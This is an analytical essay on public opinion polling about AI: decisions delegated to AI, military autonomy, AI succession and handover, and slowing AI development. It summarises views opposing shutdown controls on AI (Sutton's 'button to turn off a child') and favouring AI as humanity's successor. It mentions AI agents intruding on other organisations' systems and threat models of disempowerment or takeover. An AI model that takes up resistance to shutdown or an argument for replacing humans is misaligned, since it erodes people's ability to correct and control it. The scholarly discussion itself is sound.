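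In 2023, women in the Swiss survey rated the acceptability of AI diagnosis at 2.32 on a five-point scale and that of AI decisions to end a therapy at 1.83. Men rated them at 2.80 and 2.07. Reversibility may explain some of the difference, because a patient can get a second opinion on a diagnosis, while stopping a treatment may do irreparable damage. But ending a therapy probably also strikes people as the more serious decision, so the comparison doesn't isolate reversibility. An experiment could do so by describing the same decision with and without a right of appeal.

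In a YouGov poll, 52% of Americans said they would not consider using AI to write an email to someone, more than the 42% who ruled it out for health advice. Neither stakes nor reversibility explains this, since a clumsy email rarely does serious harm and the sender can edit a draft. Presumably these people think they should write their own messages, which fits the worry about fulfilment that Wheeler and colleagues found. But the participants in that study were keen to delegate communication, perhaps because they were so used to AI.

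### Someone to hold responsible

If a loan officer turns down an application unfairly, the applicant can demand an explanation, complain to a manager or sue the bank. If an AI turns it down, it may be unclear who should explain the decision or who was at fault. People might therefore want a human involved so that somebody can be held responsible, even if that human doesn't improve the decision.

Surveys about disclosure and legal responsibility offer some indirect evidence of which decisions people would hand over to AI. Rutgers found that 76% of adults want employers to disclose when AI evaluates workers or job applicants. About as many want companies to tell customers, and schools to tell students, when AI makes decisions about them or evaluates them. Fewer than 6% disagreed with any of these requirements. People can't contest the use of AI if they don't know about it. When YouGov asked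 who should be legally responsible if someone uses AI to create defamatory content, 49% named both the user and the company that made the AI, 25% only the user, 18% only the company, and 8% neither.

These findings don't prove that people refuse to hand decisions over to AI because of concerns about accountability. The surveys had separate questions on disclosure, liability and delegation, and someone can want companies to be liable for their AI's mistakes without minding that it makes decisions. It would help to know whether people would accept an AI parole decision if a named official had to answer for it, and how much that would matter compared with a lower error rate.

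### Lethal force

Decisions to kill have all the features that make people hesitate to hand a decision to AI: the stakes are extremely high, the result can't be undone, moral judgement is needed, and someone should be accountable. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries about military AI early in 2026. It described three non-lethal and three lethal uses, with the human role shrinking across each set of three. In the non-lethal uses, AI analysed satellite images, recommended evacuation routes, or controlled drones that jam enemy communications. In the lethal uses, it identified potential targets for air strikes, suggested attack options during combat, or detected and destroyed enemy units without human intervention.

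Respondents rated each use from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate), so 4 is neutral. The table gives the average rating for three of the uses. The last column shows how strongly people agreed, again from 1 to 7, that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control.

| Country | AI drones jam communications | AI suggests attacks | AI destroys units without a human | Machines should never decide |
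|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 4.71 | 4.45 | 3.89 | 6.13 |
| Germany | 4.91 | 4.80 | 4.15 | 6.17 |
| Finland | 4.98 | 4.58 | 4.22 | 6.12 |
| United States | 4.99 | 4.83 | 4.31 | 6.05 |
| France | 5.06 | 4.93 | 4.42 | 6.12 |
| Italy | 5.14 | 4.93 | 4.65 | 6.14 |
| Spain | 5.21 | 5.12 | 4.87 | 6.09 |
| China | 5.52 | 5.40 | 4.98 | 5.49 |
| Taiwan | 5.36 | 5.28 | 5.06 | 5.71 |

Autonomous killing was the least popular use in every country, and removing the human reduced support more when the AI could kill. Among Americans, support dropped by 0.52 points between AI that suggests attacks and AI that carries them out alone. It dropped by only 0.16 between the non-lethal uses, evacuation routes and jamming drones.

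The countries differed less than the table might suggest. Only about 5% of the variation in support for military AI was between countries, and the rest was between people in the same country. The researchers warn that the national averages are approximate, because people in different countries may use the scale differently. The strongest predictor of support was thinking that AI benefits society, followed by hawkish views about military force. Objecting to lethal autonomy on principle barely predicted support for the six uses taken together, but it did predict lower support for autonomous killing.

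American polls have found more resistance. In March 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll reported that 51% opposed the military using AI to select targets and 36% supported it. Americans gave AI that identifies potential targets a fairly favorable rating of 4.85 out of 7. "Select" suggests that the AI makes the choice, while "identify potential targets" leaves it to someone else. When YouGov asked whom people trust more with decisions about deadly force, 53% chose military leaders, 3% chose AI, and 16% trusted both equally.

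In the nine-country survey by Jungherr and colleagues, people strongly agreed that machines should never decide over life and death, yet everywhere but in Britain they rated a machine that does so as slightly more appropriate than not. Part of the reason may be that the question described a defence system destroying enemy units on a battlefield, which is about the easiest kind of autonomous killing to accept. Another reason is that people who objected to lethal autonomy on principle were more likely to give no ratings at all. In France, 28.5% said they couldn't assess any of the six uses, compared with 6.6% in China. The reported averages cover only those who did answer, so they probably make autonomous killing look more acceptable to the public than it is, especially in France.

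## Would people accept a world run by AI, or being replaced by it?

A hospital that lets AI read its scans can go back to using radiologists, but humanity might never regain control if it let AI run the world, and couldn't if it died out and left the world to AI. Some people who build AI or write about it think one of these outcomes would be good, or at least the best available. Pollsters have seldom asked the public about either, and most of the answers come from Americans.

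### Extinction, disempowerment and succession

People could lose their place to AI in several ways, and someone who dreads one of them might accept another.

Accidental extinction is the kind most familiar from films. A company builds an AI that pursues a goal its makers never intended, nobody manages to stop it, and everyone dies. Nobody wants this outcome, though some people may know they are risking it.

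Gradual disempowerment can happen without a disaster, or even an AI that seeks power. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and others, in which the economy, culture and governments drift away from what people want until humans are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". Suppose a firm replaces its managers with AI because its competitors have done so. Other firms follow, and the government ends up raising most of its taxes from AI companies instead of wages. Officials then have less reason to listen to voters, who pay little tax and can't apply pressure by striking. Each step might look sensible, and people could lose control without ever voting to give it up.

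Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set achievable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it, for example if AI disrupts the food supply so badly that nobody can plan around it.

Successionism is the view that willing succession, in which people choose to let AI take their place, would be acceptable or good. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, quotes the news site Vox, which describes successionists as people who see AI as "our rightful heir" and would hand over the world to it even if humans went extinct. Torres, a critic of the movement, objects that the term leaves out a larger group, the many people in Silicon Valley who reject succession by AI but want "posthumans" to take over from our biological species, as long as they are transformed humans, such as minds uploaded to computers.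 Whether that counts as replacement depends on whether an uploaded person is still the same person, which philosophers have argued about for decades. If a poll question just said "replaced", each respondent would have to decide whether it covered uploading.

Humans might also survive, perhaps in great comfort, while AI decides where society is heading. Supporters of this future call it handover. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes the blogger Scott Alexander's version, in which people would first satisfy themselves that a godlike AI was fully aligned, meaning that it reliably shared their values, and then ask it to arrange the world as it saw fit. Nobody has to die in a handover, so we can't infer much about whether people would accept one from their views on extinction.

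### The case for a successor

Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI market research company, has done more than most to popularise the idea of AI succeeding humanity, which he calls a "worthy successor". The Trajectory's *A State-Space of Positive Posthuman Futures* describes his podcast series as exploring which posthuman intelligences "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity". He wants people to define what would make a successor worthy and then create one, rather than let any AI that beats us have the world.

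Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, sympathetically summarizes Faggella's argument that humans have a moral duty to create a superior species and then step aside. Faggella talks about "potentia", which Shapiro takes to mean something like the spark of life. Shapiro once believed the argument and now rejects it, but he finds its factual part hard to dispute. He borrows a scheme from physicist Max Tegmark, in which trees and insects are largely stuck with what their genes dictate, humans can also learn, and machines could go further by redesigning their own hardware. If humans are physical organisms without souls, nothing in science or engineering guarantees that they will always be superior to machines.

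The moral part is that a mind's value depends on what it is like, not what it is made of. Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, said in an interview in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, "I don't think there's anything sacred about human DNA". He compared AIs to children, and asked whether a parent would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing.

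I think this has some merit if the AI has experiences and plans of its own, because switching it off might then be like killing someone. Chin and colleagues cite a similar point by the philosopher Sven Nyholm, that self-control is usually good but control over others can amount to slavery. A commenter in *Alignment and Succession*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, went further and thought it illegitimate to rule out every form of succession now, because anyone who explains what makes humans valuable has named something that a machine might have more of.

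But even if a successor would be more valuable than humans, it doesn't follow that humans should make way for it. A family doesn't have to give up its house because a happier family would enjoy it more. Sutton's comparison to parents and children also fails, because although parents expect their children to outlive them, few would be at peace with being killed by them. That difference matters because Sutton made his remark about DNA when the interviewer asked about AIs deciding to wipe out humanity.

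Another difficulty is that nobody knows how to tell whether an AI has experiences. If people let machines replace them, and those machines only behaved as if they had experiences, the resulting civilisation could have nobody in it to enjoy anything, which successionists presumably wouldn't want either.

Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, take a position in between. They argue that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value as sentient, conscious and rational beings, and that people should prevent human extinction. But if climate change or an incurable virus brought humanity close to extinction, they think it might be useful to envision a successor that could preserve this value and pass it on. This makes succession a last resort and gives nobody a reason to hasten it.

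Teslo reports hearing people in San Francisco say it would be acceptable for all humans to disappear if something better replaced them, but doesn't think this view is common even there. Handover seems to have many more supporters. Teslo estimates that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports it, as cited in Williams (2026), *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*. The figure is one person's estimate, not a survey result, but if it is even roughly right, the public's view of handover matters more in practice than its view of succession.

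### What Americans said in November 2026

The polling firm Blue Rose Research asked just over 2,000 US adults about several such futures. Teslo (2026) published the results in *Building an unpopular world* on November 28. The table shows how many people took the more cautious or hostile position on each question and how many didn't.

| Position | Share who took it | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Oppose legal rights for AI | 72% | 28% |
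| Want humans to make all major decisions | 68% | 32% |
| View an AI-run future negatively | 67% | 33% |
| Oppose a world without work | 65% | 35% |
| Reject living in a world run by superintelligent AI | 59% | 41% |
| Want no superintelligent AI agents to exist | 45% | 55% |

The last column includes people who were unsure as well as those who liked the idea. On the question about work, the 35% included 20% who welcomed a world without it and 15% who didn't know. If about 15% were also unsure about living in a world run by superintelligent AI, then roughly a quarter of adults would accept it, and about one in eight would support legal rights for AI. These are guesses, but they suggest that the minority who would live under AI is too large to dismiss as people who chose the wrong answer by mistake.

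The remaining 32% on major decisions are even harder to interpret, because someone who would let AI set interest rates but nothing else could have declined to say that humans should make all major decisions.

Some people also seem to want superintelligence without being ruled by it. Fifty-nine percent of adults rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI, but only 45% wanted no superintelligent agents at all, so at least 14% rejected an AI-run world without asking for one free of such agents. Perhaps they want very capable AI that works for people, which is also what most AI companies say they want.

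It isn't clear who paid for the poll, which matters more than usual because ITIF complained that an earlier Blue Rose survey served the Democrats. The new questions are less obviously useful in an election campaign, although a candidate running against Silicon Valley could quote them. Blue Rose drew the sample to be representative of adults. If it used web panels, as Blue Rose Research did for a survey in December 2025, and weighted them about as heavily as other pollsters do, the margin of error would be around ±3 points, too small to erase any of the five majorities. Differences in question wording could affect the results more than sampling error.

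### How much the wording may matter

A year earlier, the Heartland Institute's poll of voters under 40 found 41% support for giving AI authority over most public policy. Beliefnet reported that support was 55% among conservatives, which is surprising because they have generally been more sceptical of AI. Letting AI make most policy sounds a lot like letting it run the country, which raises the question of why support was so much higher than Blue Rose's results would suggest.

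The respondents' age is one possible reason. Another is the wording, since "authority over public policy decisions" may suggest an efficient civil service, while "a world run by superintelligent AI" suggests science fiction. Some respondents may also have been expressing distrust of politicians. *(POLL) 41% of young voters say they'd give AI government power* (2025) also reports that 35% of the same voters would let an AI system control all of the world's largest militaries, with 15% strongly in favour and 56% opposed.

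The military question mentioned a benefit, since the AI would have control "with the goal of reducing war casualties". That goal is hard to oppose, and the phrase encourages people to assume that the AI would achieve it. Even so, most young voters said no, and 40% were strongly opposed. This is probably the best evidence that people's reluctance to hand over power isn't just caused by frightening wording, although the question concerns weapons, where people are especially wary.

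Wording could also explain much of the opposition to legal rights. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024), which reports on the AIMS survey, found that 38% of Americans supported legal rights for sentient AI in 2023. Support in the Blue Rose poll was at most 28%. When a question doesn't describe the AI as sentient, people may picture software that they don't think can feel, such as a chatbot. Opposition may also have grown over three years of living with AI, and we can't separate the effects of time and wording from these two polls alone.

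None of these questions was about whether AI should take humanity's place after humans are gone. The closest evidence is in the Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, where "replacement" was among the top reasons people gave for not developing advanced AI. That finding doesn't show how many people would accept replacement under some conditions, or what those conditions would be.

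### Did the public reject AI "gone right"?

Teslo argues that the Blue Rose results show people rejecting "AI gone right". Much work on AI safety aims to prevent extinction, but the poll suggests that people might not like the world that follows even if that work succeeds. Teslo adds that Anthropic's head of alignment puts the chance of extinction above 10%, so the public would be running a serious risk for a future it finds unappealing.

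This evidence is limited because we don't know whether respondents imagined these futures going well. Most people in the Yahoo/YouGov poll thought AI was likely to become too advanced to control. Someone who expects that would see a world run by superintelligent AI as one where AI has gone wrong, however kindly the developers describe it. A fairer test of Teslo's claim would describe a future in which AI looks after people and they are healthy, safe and free to say what they like. It would also have to check that respondents believed the description, which many might not.

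The question about work is better evidence because a world without work doesn't require a rogue AI. Still, 65% opposed it. But respondents might have imagined losing their salary and getting nothing in return. Blue Rose had earlier asked 12,000 Americans to imagine robots and AI doing almost all paid work. Ramamurti's *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* reports that they believed people should share the gains broadly and equally. Some people may therefore oppose a world without work because they fear the gains would go to someone else. Others may like having a job, or the standing that comes with it. A question that guaranteed everyone a good income would show how many still objected.

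People also dispute whether AI developers consider all of these futures a success. Developers often list the end of work as a benefit, but handover is more contentious. Williams reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, denied in late November that he or his company supports it. Williams doesn't believe him, and cites Amodei's own writing and what other leaders at the company have said. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks that most AI companies and their leaders know how unwanted handover is, but have no better plan for what happens after they build superintelligence. He considers every alternative worse except not building it. If he is right, developers agree with the public that handover is undesirable, but may be bringing it about anyway.

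So I would accept a weaker version of Teslo's conclusion. Most Americans dislike these futures when they are described in a sentence, and nobody should expect them to be grateful. The poll doesn't show that they would still dislike them after hearing the most attractive honest account. Teslo also limits the claim to the social and economic side of the developers' vision. That leaves out its most popular part, which includes helping to cure cancer, something few people would presumably mind.

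### Judging a future nobody has seen

A developer could reply that people can't judge a future they haven't seen. An English farm labourer in 1800, told that hardly anyone would farm in 2026, might have expected mass hunger. He would have been wrong, because he couldn't have imagined the tractors that would replace him or the jobs his descendants would do. People who reject a world without work may be making the same mistake.

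This is a reasonable worry about any poll on the distant future, but it applies to developers too. They haven't seen this future either, and they may be unusually bad at imagining how it would feel to someone who isn't excited about AI. The farm labourer's descendants could also change course, by forming unions, winning the vote and passing laws on factory work. People who had handed the world to an AI might not be able to, so their opinions have to count before then if they are to make any difference.

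People can also object to AI rule without expecting it to make their lives less comfortable. Someone might expect to live very well under a kind dictator and still not want one. Chin and colleagues describe a distinction by the philosopher Adam Bales. AI could dominate people by actively exercising power over them, incapacitate them by undermining their ability to get what they want, or disenfranchise them by playing the key role in determining humanity's future. A benevolent AI government might avoid the first two but would still do the third. If people object to disenfranchisement, showing them how pleasant life would be won't change their minds. The Blue Rose result that 68% want humans to make all major decisions is consistent with this, but also with people thinking that AI would decide badly.

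The developer's reply is right that people's judgements about the far future depend a great deal on how much they are told about it. Experiments on human extinction show this clearly.

### Why people think extinction is bad

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) used a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit to ask people to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Nearly everybody ranks them in that order, from best to worst, so the interesting question is whether the loss from no catastrophe to 80% dead is bigger than the loss from 80% dead to everyone dead.

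Someone who cares mainly about the victims should say that losing the first 80% of humanity is worse than losing the last 20%, because four times as many people die. Someone who cares mainly about humanity's future should say that losing the last 20% is worse, because it leaves no survivors to rebuild. Schubert and colleagues describe people who give the second answer as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

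Different participants answered different versions of the question. The table shows how many of those who ranked the three outcomes in the expected order found extinction uniquely bad.

| Version of the question | British sample | American sample |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% |
| The catastrophe kills zebras, not people | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder to consider long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
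| Humanity has a very long and happy future if it survives | 77% | 67% |

In the plain version, most people seem to have been thinking about the victims. More British respondents noticed the loss of a whole species when the cause was sterility, so nobody had to die, or when the victims were zebras. The American result for sterility was only slightly above the plain version, and the difference could be due to chance. A few sentences describing a future without war, crime or sadness had by far the largest effect in both countries, turning a minority of about one in five into a clear majority.

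Among people who had made reducing existential risk their main cause, 86% found extinction uniquely bad even in the plain version of the question, without the description, although only 28 people in that group answered it. Developers and safety researchers who regularly think about the long-term future may therefore see different stakes than the public does, even when both agree that extinction would be terrible.

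None of these versions included a successor. In the version with the happy future, people read that extinction would mean the loss of all human knowledge and culture. An AI successor could preserve both. So the experiment can't show whether people value humanity's future because it would be happy, as the successionist argument requires, or because it would be human.

Some clues come from *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, for which Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) surveyed people in the United States and China between 2022 and 2024. The reasons people endorsed most strongly for thinking extinction bad were the loss of all human progress, the failure of a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who would die. Replacement by AI might avoid the first and last of these if the AI preserved our knowledge and humans died out painlessly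 by having no more children. It would still fail the duty to future generations, unless people are willing to count AIs as the next generation, as Sutton seems to. Participants also tended to think that extinction without suffering would be bad, though less bad than a painful extinction.

A survey by Schubert and colleagues also gives reason to doubt that a happy successor would win many people over. They asked 183 people in the United States whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence, and the average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, just above neutral. People who aren't sure that an extra happy human improves the world will probably be even less impressed by an extra happy machine.

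Not everyone thinks extinction would be bad, however. In Coleman and colleagues' three surveys, 66% to 70% called it bad, 21% to 27% called it neither good nor bad, and 7% to 9% called it good. The last group was only 12 to 17 people in each survey, and they may have been thinking of the environment rather than of anything that would come after us. The people who answered "neither" matter more for successionism, because there are many more of them and a good successor might lead them to approve. The American and Chinese samples gave similar answers, but the Chinese sample had only 143 people, recruited online, so it is weak evidence about China as a whole.

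Researchers don't appear to have tested how people would react if an AI successor were added to the version where everyone becomes sterile. In such an experiment, some participants would read that humanity dies out and nothing follows, others that conscious, happy AIs carry on human knowledge, and a third group that the AIs do so without feeling anything. If conscious successors made extinction seem much less bad and unconscious ones didn't, people would be judging roughly as Faggella and Sutton hope. If neither made much difference, people would be objecting to the end of humans itself. Researchers could also tell some participants that humanity had voted for its own succession, because people might object less to replacement itself than to someone else choosing it for them.

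## Do people want AI development slowed or stopped until it can be controlled?

The pace of AI development is already a political dispute. By September 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had intruded on other organisations' computer systems, and Dario Amodei had called for companies to moderate the pace. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins".

*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compared five national polls from that year. Quinnipiac, AP-NORC and Fox News ran one each, and YouGov ran one for the Economist and one for CBS News.

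| Poll | What it asked | Dates in 2026 | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | Should US AI companies stop or slow "developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated", keep the current pace, or move faster? | 24–27 September | 1,202 adults, ±3.5 | 77% stop or slow |
| Economist/YouGov | Is AI "advancing too quickly or too slowly"? | 2–5 October | 1,381 registered voters, ±3.4 | 71% too quickly |
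| AP-NORC | Is AI technology in the US developing too fast, not fast enough, or about right? | 24–28 September | 2,140 adults, ±2.9 | 64% too fast |
| Fox News | Is the use of AI in the US moving too quickly, too slowly, or about right? | 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters, ±3 | 59% too quickly |
| CBS/YouGov | What should US AI companies do about the speed of AI research and development? | 16–18 September | 2,051 adults, ±2.5 | 55% stop or slow |

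Three of the polls asked people to judge the current pace, while Quinnipiac and CBS asked what companies should do about it. Someone might think AI is moving too fast and still want American companies to carry on because Chinese companies will. Quinnipiac and AP-NORC interviewed people on almost the same days, but the share who supported stopping or slowing AI in Quinnipiac's poll was 13 points higher than the share who thought it was developing too fast in AP-NORC's. Presumably some people have no complaint about the pace but would give up some speed for a safety check.

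The dates probably matter less, because 71% of Americans told YouGov (2026) in early May that AI was advancing too fast, the same share as in October. The October figure, however, covered only registered voters.

### Twenty-two points in about a week

The widest gap, 22 points, is between Quinnipiac and CBS, although both asked what companies should do. The margin of error for the difference between two independent polls is the square root of the sum of their squared margins, which here is √(3.5² + 2.5²), or about ±4.3 points. The gap is about five times that, so random sampling error can't explain it.

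News probably can't explain the difference between the two polls either. CBS finished polling six days before Quinnipiac began, and Amodei's appeal and Trump's reply came before both polls. The full answers are a better clue.

| What AI companies should do | Quinnipiac | CBS/YouGov |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 30% | 12% |
| Slow down | 47% | 43% |
| Keep the current pace | 14% | 37% |
| Go faster | 5% | 7% |

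Support for slowing down is nearly the same in both polls, but Quinnipiac found far more people who wanted to stop and far fewer who wanted to keep the current pace. Quinnipiac's wording probably shifted many people's answers by one step, with some choosing slowing instead of the current pace and about as many choosing stopping instead of slowing. It seems unlikely that a change in wording would move a fifth of Americans all the way from keeping the current pace to stopping.

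The phrase "until their safety can be evaluated" could easily have increased support for stopping or slowing AI development. It makes stopping temporary, and perhaps brief, since evaluating a system's safety requires much less than proving it safe. It also gives people a reason to slow down. Quinnipiac included the phrase only in the options to stop or slow, so people who wanted safety evaluations without slowing development had no suitable answer. They might well have chosen slowing as the nearest option that mentioned safety.

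Quinnipiac also asked about "powerful AI systems", while CBS asked about AI research and development in general, which could include a hospital's work on reading scans. People may be more willing to stop work on powerful systems. The polls also used different methods: Quinnipiac's interviewers telephone people, while YouGov's volunteers answer online. People who hear a list of options tend to favour the last one, but the last option in Quinnipiac's question was moving faster, so this tendency should have lowered the 77% if it had any effect.

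We can't tell how much of the 22 points comes from the safety phrase alone. A pollster could find out by asking a random half of one sample the question with the phrase and the other half the same question without it.

### An earlier test of wording

YouGov ran an experiment of this kind in April 2023, on a different question. The Future of Life Institute had just organised an open letter asking AI developers to pause some of their work for at least six months, and a first YouGov poll had found 69% support for a six-month pause. The poll question mentioned that more than 1,000 people had signed the letter and that they feared "profound risks to society and humanity", but it included no counterargument. YouGov therefore randomly assigned 1,000 adult citizens to three versions of the question.

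The plain version, which was only about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, got 57% support and 22% opposition. The original wording got 61% and 19%. A third version, which added critics' objections that the letter overstated the risks and threatened research with large benefits, got 60% and 20%.

YouGov concluded that wording had little effect among the versions it tested. But with about 333 people per version, the margin of error for a difference between two versions is around ±8 points, so the test could easily have missed a five- or six-point effect. None of the versions made the pause depend on a safety evaluation, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of Quinnipiac's phrase.

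Support for the original wording was 69% in the first poll and 61% in the second, a larger difference than any between the three versions. The first poll was taken soon after the letter's release, and respondents had just been asked whether AI would overtake human intelligence. Either could have raised support, though in the second poll the question followed a series of alarming ones about human extinction.

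Another 2023 poll, by Public First, offered more options. It found that 33% wanted to slow AI development, 39% wanted it to continue at about the same pace and 11% wanted to accelerate it, according to AI Impacts, a research group that has collected surveys on AI. So most people that year accepted a pause when asked to support or oppose one, but only a third chose slowing when they could also choose the current pace. CBS also offered the current pace as an option, and 55% chose slowing or stopping. Its question wasn't identical to Public First's, but the difference is some evidence that Americans really have become keener on slowing down.

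### What people choose it over

Many people with no opinion seem to call the pace of AI development "about right" when a poll doesn't offer "not sure" as an answer. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a February survey that did offer it. 16% chose "not sure", and 19% thought the pace was about right. In the Fox News poll a month earlier, 1% didn't know and 33% thought the pace was about right. The share who thought AI was moving too quickly hardly differed, at 63% for Pew and 59% for Fox. Some of the 37% in the CBS poll who wanted to keep the current pace may also have had no opinion, since almost everyone in that poll gave an answer.

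Taking away the middle option has the opposite effect. In a Fox News poll from December 2025, about eight in ten voters preferred careful development that manages the risks, and two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. A month later, only 59% told the same pollster that AI was moving too quickly. The gap of about 21 points is nearly as large as the one between Quinnipiac and CBS, and it can't come from using different pollsters. "Careful" is also easier to agree with than "slow".

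Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reports a similar two-way choice, in which 77% wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs, and 23% wanted them to move fast, even if that led to mistakes. The question at least included a drawback of going slowly. But its wording implied that going slowly means getting AI right, which is part of what people disagree about.

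The AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll shows most clearly that support for a ban depends on the alternative. It asked likely voters about banning AI systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe. Voters preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but they preferred mandatory safety and security standards to the ban by 66% to 21%. Support for the ban was therefore about two-thirds lower when the alternative was standards. The AI Policy Institute reasonably interprets the first result as a rejection of unregulated AI more than a call for prohibition.

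The standards option required guardrails to prevent AI from evading human control, so the result doesn't mean 66% of voters would let companies build AI that nobody can control. In the same poll, 82% agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control of it. Strictly enforced standards would let development of the most powerful systems continue only if engineers knew how to build such guardrails. Otherwise, the standards would halt those systems much as the ban would. Voters who chose standards over a ban may simply have been more optimistic that companies could meet them.

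### Superhuman AI and the option of never

In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute surveyed Americans in more detail about the kind of AI that worries it most. The institute is not neutral on this question. It organised the 2023 letter, and it launched the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition, the same month it published this survey.

For *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 US adults by text message and through an online panel between 29 September and 5 October, and weighted the answers. Its reported margin of error of ±2.2 points doesn't seem to allow for the weighting, so the true margin is probably larger.

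Respondents read descriptions of two kinds of AI. "Expert-level AI" would pursue complex goals independently and match skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks, such as diagnosing patients or running a research project. "Superhuman AI" would significantly exceed the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is close to the usual definition of superintelligence. Examples of what it could do included inventing new technologies, improving itself, and planning well enough to "outmaneuver human organizations".

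Sixty-four percent wanted superhuman AI either never built (30%) or delayed until it was proven safe and controllable (about 34%). For expert-level AI, those shares were 17% and 40%.

The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) emphasises that only 5% wanted either technology as quickly as possible, and presents this as the share who support the status quo. That undercounts them, because 16% were willing to see superhuman AI developed either as quickly as possible or through normal business processes, and the latter arguably describes what AI companies were doing.

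### Were the questions leading?

The descriptions were more balanced than one might expect from a campaign group. Respondents read that proponents expected "enormous benefits" from superhuman AI and that critics warned of "extreme risks", and they rated six reasons to develop it and six reasons not to. But some details leaned towards alarm. Respondents read that many AI researchers believed the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could take months or even weeks, but not that other researchers expect it to take much longer.

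The answer options probably mattered more. Few people would want a company to build something before anyone had shown it to be safe, and "proven safe and controllable" doesn't specify who would judge the proof, how long it might take, or what people would miss in the meantime. Respondents could have chosen it whether they imagined one year of testing or fifty. The 30% who said never are easier to interpret, since they rejected superhuman AI even though they could have asked for proof instead.

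The survey also suggests that people agreed to proposals without thinking much about how they fit together. Sixty-four percent supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it was proven safe. Yet regulating AI "like software" was among the three most popular approaches, ahead of the pause, although governments usually let companies release software without having to prove anything first. At least 28% of respondents must have supported both, which they could do because they rated each approach separately.

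The reasons people gave are hard to rank. The table shows the share of people who called each one a good reason to develop superhuman AI or a good reason not to.

| Reason to develop it | Good reason | Reason not to develop it | Good reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving major scientific challenges | 67% | Possible human extinction | 66% |
| Creating abundance | 66% | AI becoming impossible to control | 66% |
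| Competing with other countries | 59% | AI replacing human decision-making | 65% |
| Ending disease, ageing and death | 58% | Power for whoever creates it | 65% |
| Exploring and settling space | 56% | AI improving beyond human intervention | 64% |
| Expanding human abilities and consciousness | 53% | Transformation of society and values | 61% |

The Future of Life Institute's summary highlights "replacement" and "extinction", which rank highest among the six reasons against, but five of the six are within two points of each other, so the order means little. "Replacement" here means AI replacing human decision-making, not humanity itself.

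Twenty-three percent called possible human extinction a *bad* reason not to develop superhuman AI. Some of them probably thought extinction too unlikely to matter. Others may have misread the question, because "bad reason not to develop" is a confusing phrase. If so, the survey understates how many people think these risks count against building it.

### How much support survives

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a law that would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Data for Progress polled more than 1,300 likely voters on the bill and found that 68% supported it and 25% opposed it, according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site.

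That 68% can't all be support for a permanent ban, because people had to accept or reject the two measures together, and someone who wanted only the pause might well have accepted the ban to get it. The Future of Life Institute's survey offered never building superhuman AI and waiting for proof of safety as separate options, and fewer than half of the people who chose one of the two chose never. A year later, 45% in the Blue Rose poll wanted no superintelligent agents to exist, but that question had no option to wait for proof of safety.

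Even fewer people support stopping AI development in general when the question doesn't present the stop as temporary. The 12% in the CBS poll is the best estimate of how many Americans want companies to stop outright. The 30% in the Quinnipiac poll were willing to stop development until someone could evaluate the systems' safety, which might take only months.

Across the five polls, support for either slowing or stopping AI development ranges from 55% to 77%, if "too fast" answers count as support. The lowest and highest figures come from somewhat different questions. About 55% want companies to slow down or stop when the question gives no reason to and offers the current pace as an option. About 77% would accept a slowdown or a stop for the sake of a safety evaluation. The lower figure is the better estimate of how many voters already want a slowdown. A politician who proposed a slowdown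 tied to safety tests could hope for support nearer the higher figure, though it might fall once opponents brought up China.

Digital Today mentions a Politico survey in which an even lower share, 44%, said AI was developing too fast, although about two-thirds supported stronger regulation or broader guidelines. Far fewer people want AI developed faster. Between 1% and 8% chose that answer in the five polls, and the share reached about 20% only when pollsters removed the middle option and offered a reason for speed, such as breakthroughs or staying ahead of China.

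## How do views differ between countries and social groups?

Americans are among the most worried people in the world about AI, so polls of Americans are a poor guide to what people elsewhere want. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI*, which covers 25 countries, found that about half of US adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life in the first half of 2025, compared with 16% in South Korea. American opinion had hardly changed by June 2026, when 52% were mainly concerned and 9% mainly excited, according to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026).

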